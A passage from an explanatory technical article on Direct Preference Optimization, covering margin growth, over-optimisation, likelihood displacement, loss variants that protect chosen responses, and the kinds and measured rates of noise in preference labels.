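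Even when h is finite, each response's probability can move far from its original value. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not the distance of either one from the reference model. One remedy is to give each response its own target. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) lists one such loss, Cal-DPO, which adds two squared terms to a logistic term. One squared term draws the chosen response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β), and the other draws the rejected response's log-ratio towards −1/(2β).

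### What limits the margin in practice?

An infinite optimum matters only if training gets far enough towards it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can curb the overfitting, and the weight also slows the approach because it shrinks as the margin grows. In the simplified equation from *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, a single-label pair takes about 360 times as long to reach a margin of 8 as to reach a margin of 2. Many runs last only one epoch, so each pair contributes directly to just one update.

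The network's parameters are also shared between pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) observes that a parametrised policy can express only a subset of all possible reward functions as implicit rewards. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs that the network cannot tell apart, each with one label, and 80 of the labels favour the more concise response. No single pair has a finite optimum, but the network has to give all 100 the same margin. This in effect pools their labels, and the best common margin is log 4, or 1.39.

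Even with pooling, the optimum can still be infinite. In a linear model, this happens when some change to the parameters raises the margin on every training pair, because a larger change in the same direction always lowers the loss further. A model with billions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of pairs may well have such a direction, because it can memorise the differences between similar pairs.

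Measured margins have often been modest. The curvature that Qu, Han and colleagues recorded in the LSC-DPO experiments corresponds to a margin of about 0.45, if all pairs had the same positive margin. That is the optimum for a pair with 61% agreement, so the average pair was far from the region where the weight vanishes, although a minority of pairs could still have had very large margins.

These limits weaken the claim that DPO policies become deterministic, but β alone still doesn't determine the policy's distance from the reference. If training ends before the margins settle, the distance also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the gradient. In Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.0005, an extreme case, the policy hardly moved, even though the endpoint for a pair with 90% agreement would be h ≈ 4,400.

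### Over-optimisation in experiments

In over-optimisation, a model's responses get worse while training continues to improve the objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

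With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With a small β, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through a single epoch, after about 180 updates, and then got worse as the divergence continued to grow. Limiting training to one epoch therefore did not prevent the decline, though stopping much earlier would have helped.

IPO did better than the other two. It ended at lower KL divergences for the same β and seemed less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The lower divergence is partly due to how β is scaled, since the same β sets an endpoint closer to the reference model for IPO. The largest model's flatter curve is better evidence for Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument.

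The results for SLiC complicate that argument. Its hinge loss stops pushing a pair's responses apart once their margin reaches 1. If unbounded margins were the main cause of the decline, SLiC should have resembled IPO, but it performed about as DPO did. Unlike SLiC, IPO pulls back margins that overshoot the target, which can happen when updates from other pairs increase them. This may explain IPO's advantage, although the experiment did not isolate that feature.

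In RLHF, quality also rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, even though the KL penalty acts directly on the policy. Rafailov and colleagues applied a formula fitted to RLHF, in which quality equals d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. It fit their win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The decline is therefore not specific to methods whose margins can grow without limit.

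They offer a different explanation: the pairs cover a tiny share of the possible responses, and the loss leaves the rest largely unconstrained. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain one label for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁. The best margin is zero, which is finite, but a policy can achieve it by giving y₁ and y₂ 0.5% each and y₃ 99%, or by giving y₁ and y₂ 50% each. Setting a target for the margin therefore cannot stop probability from moving to y₃. In a toy task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

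Newer work finds the same pattern. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common among methods of this kind. Its method, ε-DPO, adjusts the penalty's strength during training and reached a higher best performance than DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared several earlier remedies at β = 0.01, and all except χPO still over-optimised. Houliston and colleagues explain that χPO replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence.

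The importance-sampling paper's method, IS-DPO, avoided the decline at β = 0.01 by stopping at a KL divergence of about 30, which the paper compares to early stopping. At β = 0.1, it moved farther from the reference than the other methods and performed better. Keeping the policy close to the reference therefore does not always improve performance, and a useful limit has to allow enough movement for the policy to learn the preferences.

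IPO makes the result less sensitive to when training ends, at least in the larger Pythia models, but the summarisation tests by Tang and colleagues suggest that it doesn't produce a clearly better model than DPO with a suitable β. This evidence supports a weaker claim than that of Houliston and colleagues, who describe IPO as a way to train to convergence without tricks such as early stopping.

Choosing when to stop training is difficult because the training statistics are poor indicators of response quality. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly. Wills and colleagues give a reason to expect this for ranking accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each margin. Raising a margin from 2 to 20 leaves the ranking unchanged, but at β = 0.1 it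 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e¹⁸⁰. A developer who relies on early stopping therefore has to generate responses during training and have someone judge them, which DPO's training procedure otherwise avoids.

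## Why can the chosen response become less likely while the loss falls?

The loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower it by making both responses less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected response falls further. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports an example from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, so the log-ratio difference grew by 14.45 even though the chosen responses became about 150,000 times less probable.

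*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. Since probabilities sum to one, some other responses become more likely, and whether that matters depends on what those responses are.

### One step of training

Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w | x) and g_l the gradient of log π(y_l | x). A step of gradient descent on one pair changes the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times βσ(−m). For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters. (An inner product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) This gives

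Δ log π(y_w | x) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ log π(y_l | x) ≈ C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where ‖g‖² is the inner product of a gradient with itself, or its squared length.

The term g_w·g_l appears in both lines. If it is positive, pushing one response's probability up or down moves the other's in the same direction, so pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap between the two log-probabilities grows whether each one rises or falls.

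That leaves three possible outcomes, shown here with the changes in units of C.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

When the inner product of the two responses' gradients is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Suppose instead that the inner product is 1.5 and the squared lengths are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one. The chosen response then gains 1 from the push to raise it and loses 1.5 from the push to lower the rejected response. Both responses become less likely, but the rejected one falls five times as fast, so the margin grows and the loss falls. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both can become more likely, which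 is a problem when the aim is to stop the model from writing the rejected response at all, as in safety training.

The chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is greater than ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer. Two likely reasons are that longer responses tend to have larger gradients, and so do responses made of less probable tokens.

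### Why the gradient weight doesn't prevent it

The DPO weight, σ(−m), appears only in C, which multiplies both changes. A smaller weight makes the chosen response's probability fall more slowly but cannot make it rise. The same is true of any loss that depends only on the margin, as long as its weight is positive, so replacing the logistic curve with a hinge or a square doesn't remove the problem. IPO's weight turns negative once the margin exceeds its target, which reverses both changes.

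Yuan and colleagues observed this when they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with several losses. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both tended to fall, as did their per-token averages under IPO. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO.

The formula describes a plain gradient step on a single pair. In a batch, the gradients of other pairs also affect the likelihood of the chosen response, and each pair's contribution is scaled by its weight, so the weights can change the sign of the total. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW also change the inner products. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting a particular run.

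### Shared words

Two responses that share many words tend to have similar gradients. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that is identical except for one word in the middle, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The words before the difference have identical contexts in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. At the differing word, the gradient makes the chosen word more likely and the rejected word less likely, as intended.

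The problem arises in the shared words that follow the word that differs. DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after the chosen word and lowers it after the rejected word. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model is more certain of the shared words when they follow the chosen word. The gradient of a log-probability is larger when the model is less certain, so the downward push is stronger. Because the two contexts are similar, that push also lowers the probability of "sentiment" in the chosen response.

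Suppose the model gives the chosen word a probability of 0.95 and the rejected word 0.05. It gives each later word that the two responses share a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.5 after the rejected one, and each shared word has only one alternative. In units of the step size, the log-probability of the chosen word rises by 1 − 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.1, while that of each shared word falls by 0.08. (The paper's formula for the differing word has two signs reversed and would give 1.9.) With two shared words, the total fall of 0.16 exceeds the rise of 0.1, so the whole chosen response becomes less likely, and each further shared word lowers its probability more.

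To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When each response was a single word, the chosen response became more likely. When both responses ended in the same words, the chosen response became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. They also compared the gradients of the two responses token by token. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine close to 1.

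In the runs with shared endings, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too inaccurate. Other pairs in the data could also have contributed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared words make displacement worse, but not the exact threshold.

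### Similar hidden states

Responses can also be entangled without sharing any words. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's own vector, its unembedding. Yuan and colleagues analyse one-word responses with the hidden embedding held fixed, in which case the chosen word always becomes more likely. In a real network, training also changes the hidden embedding, and Razin and colleagues show that this can make the chosen word less likely.

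For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way. In a made-up example, "No" has the vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 1) and "Yes" has (1, 1), where the first number runs from negative to affirmative. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 0), because the two words differ only in how negative they are. A small movement of size a changes the score of "No" by −a, of "Never" by −2a and of "Yes" by +a. If the probabilities start at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the log-probability of "No" falls by 0.05a, that of "Never" falls by 1.05a, and that of "Yes" rises by 1.95a. The loss falls because the preference for "No" over "Never" has become stronger, but both words have lost probability to "Yes".

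These vectors are invented, but Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
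|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

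When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went to other spellings of the same answer, which is harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, much of the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, because the effect appeared in this experiment with one prompt and single-token responses, even in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning. But training on a single prompt is an extreme setting, so the size of the falls is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

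For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same theory. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with hidden embeddings in place of g_w and g_l. A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The exact theory weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients are positive and set them all to 1, so the score is an approximation. Computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data.

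The score was tested on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by training on five groups of 512 pairs, each taken from a different point in the ranking. Across the five groups, the higher the score, the more the chosen responses fell in log-probability. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that separate the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not identify the pairs that caused this drop.

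The failure of edit distance is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' results on shared words, because their test compared near-identical sentences of equal length, whereas responses in UltraFeedback also differ greatly in length. Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. This agrees with the condition on the gradients, which requires the rejected response's gradient to have the larger norm.

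### Where does the lost probability go?

Razin and colleagues identify which tokens gain probability when responses are one token long, but they describe the general case as open. Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a partial answer in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones, and they asked where the probability had gone.

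Their explanation starts from the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Suppose training only pushes down a rejected token. Its score falls in proportion to 1 − π, where π is its probability, and every other token's score rises in proportion to that token's probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore has the largest score increase. Because probabilities must sum to one, its probability can rise while those of all the other tokens fall.

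The table shows one large step (of size 1) when the rejected token starts out unlikely and when it starts out likely. The other three tokens have the same relative probabilities in both cases.

| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before → after | Likely rejected token: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.354 → 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.101 → 0.116 |
| C | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.045 → 0.049 |
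| Rejected | 0.010 → 0.002 | 0.500 → 0.314 |

When the rejected token is already unlikely, it has little probability to lose. Its probability falls by only 0.008, but token A's rises by 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. If B was the first word of a good answer, that answer has become less likely even though no label marked it as rejected. When the rejected token starts at 0.50, the other three tokens all become more likely. Ren and Sutherland call the transfer to the most likely token the squeezing effect. They prove that the probability of the rejected token must fall and that of the most likely other token must rise. The effect on the remaining tokens is a general tendency, which is stronger when the model is already confident and when the rejected token is less likely.

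DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete in the same context, the side effects of the two pushes cancel, so the scores of the other tokens stay the same. Once the two responses have diverged, their contexts differ and the cancellation is incomplete. Pushing down each later rejected token then shifts probability towards the tokens the model already favoured there, and some of that change carries over to similar contexts through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a single softmax, and they acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in a full language model.

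The measurements in *Gradient-Gated DPO* fit this account. While the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing might also explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference training. They found that the probability of the chosen responses fell more when the model had been fine-tuned for longer before DPO, as one would expect if squeezing is stronger in more confident models.

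Other papers give slightly different causes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the effect to rejected responses that already have very low probability. The DPO weight on such pairs is often not small enough to stop training from lowering that probability further. Houliston and colleagues also warn that doing so can make unrelated responses relatively more likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where errors grow quickly when training pushes a response's probability down. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

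If unlikely rejected responses are the problem, sampling both responses from the policy itself should help, since a model seldom generates text to which it assigns a very low probability. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on the model's own responses. Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals shows that such sampling doesn't fully solve the problem.

### A model that learned to refuse less

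Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model ranked the two responses when both were of the same type. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

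On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The falls on the held-out prompts were similar. The models had no other training goal, such as being helpful, that could have traded off against refusing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. As with "No" against "Never", the model learns to prefer one refusal to another, and the probability moves to something that is neither. The refusal rate dropped as before when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, but it also dropped when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, so the reward model's judgement was probably not the cause.

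Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell beyond that. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant response. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter removes pairs because their two responses are too similar, which is a separate reason from having incorrect labels.

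This is the best evidence that displacement can do real harm, but it comes from a narrow kind of data. Most pairs contained two answers of the same kind, and a simple rule that dropped such pairs might have achieved much of what the score did.

### When is a fall harmless?

Ordinary DPO usually improves a model. Razin and colleagues take its record on general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there, which by their definition means that the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one.

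There are good reasons to expect the chosen response to become less likely in many cases. The probability of one exact text is a poor measure of whether the model gives that answer. If a chosen response has 100 tokens, a fall of 11.90 in its log-probability is a fall of about 11% in the average probability of each token, and the model may just have shifted probability to a different wording. The chosen response may also be mediocre. In many datasets it is only the better of two answers from an unfinished model, and a good policy should replace both. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal change is unclear for such pairs, but they worry about cases where the chosen response is known to be good, such as a correct proof or an answer from a much stronger model.

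*MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues a more general argument for expecting the chosen responses to become less likely. Suppose these responses are typical samples from the reference model, as they roughly are if developers have just fine-tuned that model on them. The average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over such samples is minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, measured over the reference model's responses. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero, when the policy matches the reference, and any change to the policy, good or bad, lowers it.

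The argument holds for averages over the whole distribution, but *MaPPO* overstates it by calling the fall inevitable. A training set is a tiny sample of all possible responses, and a model can make every response in it more likely by making others less likely. Razin and colleagues found that chosen responses became more likely in the groups with low CHES scores. We also can't use the argument to work out which responses gain probability, so it doesn't help us distinguish a harmless fall from the one in the refusal experiment.

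Pushing rejected responses down may itself be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's update into its upward and downward parts and measures which way each moves the model. The downward part had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on data like the training set, but it began to help on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than plain fine-tuning on good responses. If so, a remedy that weakens the downward push too much would lose some of DPO's advantage.

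A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a reason to check the model's current outputs, but it is not by itself a sign of failure.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

Suppose a loss multiplies the chosen gradient by d_w and the rejected gradient by d_l. The chosen response's log-probability changes by d_w‖g_w‖² − d_l g_w·g_l, times the learning rate. In DPO the two multipliers are equal. Raising d_w relative to d_l makes it easier for the chosen response to become more likely, but harder for the rejected one to become less likely. In the earlier example, where the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one and the inner product is 1.5, both happen if d_w/d_l is between 1.5 and about 2.7.

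Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length, which sets the ratio to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, or 2 in this example. The chosen response then becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. This method requires computing the two gradients separately for every pair.

A simpler option is to add α times the negative log-probability of the chosen response to the loss. This amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alongside DPO, and it raises d_w from βσ(−m) to βσ(−m) + α. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two terms can be very unequal. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, α is at least ten times as large as βσ(−m), and its share of d_w grows as the DPO weight σ(−m) shrinks.

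DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when it is needed. It replaces the margin with

r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w),

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. As long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Once it becomes less likely, the expression turns into (1 + λ)r_w − r_l, so the ratio d_w/d_l rises to 1 + λ. The penalty therefore pulls the chosen response back towards its starting point but does nothing to raise it further.

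Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces π(y_l | x) in the margin with the mixture

λπ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x),

with λ between 0 and 1. Even if the policy's probability for the rejected response drops to zero, the mixture stays above (1 − λ) times its original value. With λ = 0.5, the rejected response can contribute at most log 2, or 0.69, to the log-ratio difference. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from the chosen response. At the start of training the ratio d_w/d_l is 1/λ, or 2, and it grows as the rejected response becomes less likely.

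The bound also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. Training starts with the two log-ratios equal, and if the loss on the pair never increases, the chosen response's log-ratio never falls below the rejected one's, which is never below log(1 − λ). The chosen response therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, or half of it when λ = 0.5. This guarantee requires that the loss on the pair never increases, and updates from other pairs can raise it. Bounded-DPO also doesn't stop policies from becoming too certain, because its loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1.

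In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, the losses with an extra term for the chosen response, including DPO-Positive, made that response more likely. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and found the same for direct fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO. Direct fine-tuning drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and took the policy far from the reference, while the other two methods kept the policy close to the reference.

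They then compared the final models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with added fine-tuning term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

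Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three columns, beating DPO by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 items, so chance could move a score by almost 2 points. The other two remedies had raised the chosen responses' probability in the earlier test, but each did worse than DPO in one column, so making the chosen response more likely doesn't reliably make the model better.

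Cho and colleagues' theoretical case against DPO-Positive is also stronger than their experimental evidence. They argue that its loss, like DPO's, can reach its minimum simply by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. In a toy task with four possible responses per prompt, some responses outside the data did gain probability under DPO-Positive. In the Qwen run, however, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended.

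### Weighting individual tokens

These losses treat each response as a whole, but only some of its tokens cause the entanglement. The rejected response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so g_w·g_l is also a sum, with one term per rejected token. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may contain ten correct steps and one mistake. The correct steps have gradients similar to those of the chosen response, and DPO pushes down their probability along with that of the mistake.

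*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to rejected tokens whose gradients align with those of chosen responses. Before training, it computes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score. It divides each score by the largest absolute score in the response and weights the token by σ(−s), where s is the result. The token most aligned with the chosen response can get a weight as low as 0.27, an unrelated token gets 0.5, and a strongly opposed one gets up to 0.73. The weights stay fixed during DPO training.

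Suppose the inner product of 1.5 in the earlier example comes from two tokens that contribute 1.7 and −0.2. Their weights would be 0.27 and 0.53, and the total would fall to about 0.35. That is below ‖g_w‖² = 1, so the chosen response would now become more likely. Halving the weight of every rejected token would also have been enough here, since it gives 0.75, so evidence is needed that it matters which tokens get the lower weights. Dutulescu and colleagues checked this and report that random or uniform weights with the same average did worse.

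They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs, with three runs per method, and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At β = 0.1 the method averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 for the model before preference training. Nearly three-quarters of the gain over DPO came from two benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and LiveCodeBench (coding). On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the method scored 29.76 and DPO 33.26. A rival method, AAO, lowers the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response, without considering their context. It averaged 40.52, less than plain DPO, which suggests that matching words alone is too crude.

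The larger difference appeared at lower β. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that, until at β = 0.002 the model had lost almost all of its ability. The weighted version kept improving and reached its highest average, 47.82, at β = 0.002. That is higher than DPO's best result at any β, so a poor choice of β for DPO doesn't fully explain the advantage. But both methods used the same learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have prevented DPO's decline at small β.

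These scores measure the model's abilities, not changes in the probability of the chosen responses. They fit the idea that DPO fails at small β because it suppresses useful text in rejected responses. But the weights also reduce the total downward pressure on those responses, which alone would slow the damage. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though the same weights can be reused for many runs on the same data.

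## How noisy is preference data, and in what ways?

The methods in the previous section change how hard DPO pushes each response's probability up or down, but they all rely on the label to identify the better response. Labels can be unreliable for several reasons, and papers on preference training tend to call all of them "noise".

### Five kinds of noise

The simplest kind of noise is random reversal, where an annotator clicks the wrong button or loses concentration and records the opposite of what they prefer. The risk is the same for every pair.

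Other errors depend on the pair. A judge who favours long answers will mostly go wrong when the worse response is the longer one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test with 23 answers containing a numbered list, each padded with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. These models are obsolete, but human annotators may have similar weaknesses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that errors are more likely when responses are long or hard to read, and estimate a separate error rate for each pair from such features.

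When two responses are about equally good, the label is nearly random even if nobody has made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so DPO needs a winner for every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that developers commonly discard such near-ties, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. One person may prefer a two-sentence answer and another a full page, and both labels correctly record their annotator's preference. Finally, someone can plant false labels, and these need not follow any fixed error rate.

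### The random-flip model

Much of the theory of noisy preferences concerns random reversal. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, for example, build their framework on random flips. Let p be the clean preference probability, the chance that y₁ beats y₂ before any labelling error, and let ε be the flip rate, the chance that an error reverses the label. The recorded label favours y₁ if y₁ won and no error occurred, or if y₂ won and an error reversed the result. The observed preference probability is therefore

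q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Errors move q closer to ½, but as long as ε is below ½, they don't change which response gets most of the labels. For example, p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 give q = 0.74.

With a single ε for the whole dataset, the formula describes only random reversal. Giving each pair its own ε, as Xu and colleagues do, extends it to errors that depend on the pair. The error rate can then exceed ½ on some pairs, such as those where the worse response is much longer, and collecting more labels from the same judges would only confirm the wrong answer. Near-ties and disagreement are values of p between 0 and 1, close to ½ for a near-tie, and don't involve flips. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* treats mislabelling and uncertainty as separate noise models.

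Some papers remove the distinction by assumption. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) sets p = 1 for every pair, so q = 1 − ε and every minority opinion counts as an error. A dataset with one label per pair cannot disprove this assumption, because very different values of p and ε can produce the same q. The last two columns of the table assume that each annotator has a fixed opinion on the pair and makes errors independently each time.

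| Situation | p | ε | q | Two annotators agree | One annotator gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion splits 60/40, no errors | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 52% | 100% |
| Opinion splits 75/25, some errors | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 52% | 58% |
| Everyone prefers y₁, many errors | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 52% | 52% |

A single label favours y₁ with a probability of 60% in all three rows. Asking more people would give a better estimate of q, but it wouldn't separate p from ε. Asking the same person again would separate them, at least for random errors. But if a long answer misled the annotator the first time, it will probably do so again, so asking again may not reveal the error.

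### Where "20% to 40%" comes from

Papers often motivate noise-tolerant training by stating that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give this as the usual range for real-world datasets. The range comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. Gao and colleagues based the range on a table of rates they compiled from other papers, and didn't audit any labels themselves.

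The table's only row for human labels gives a noise rate of 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat models. In the original study, however, the labellers were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered experts. Two labellers agreed on 81% of pairs when both picked a winner, and on 63% when ties counted as a third answer. They therefore disagreed on 19% and 37% of pairs, which are the two ends of the range in the table. The study measured how often two skilled people disagreed, and nobody had checked the labels against a correct answer.

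The disagreement rate is also higher than the error rate that could cause it. Suppose every pair has a clear winner and each annotator errs independently with probability ε. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies an ε of about 11%. The 37% can't be converted this way because it includes cases where one person chose a tie and the other a winner.

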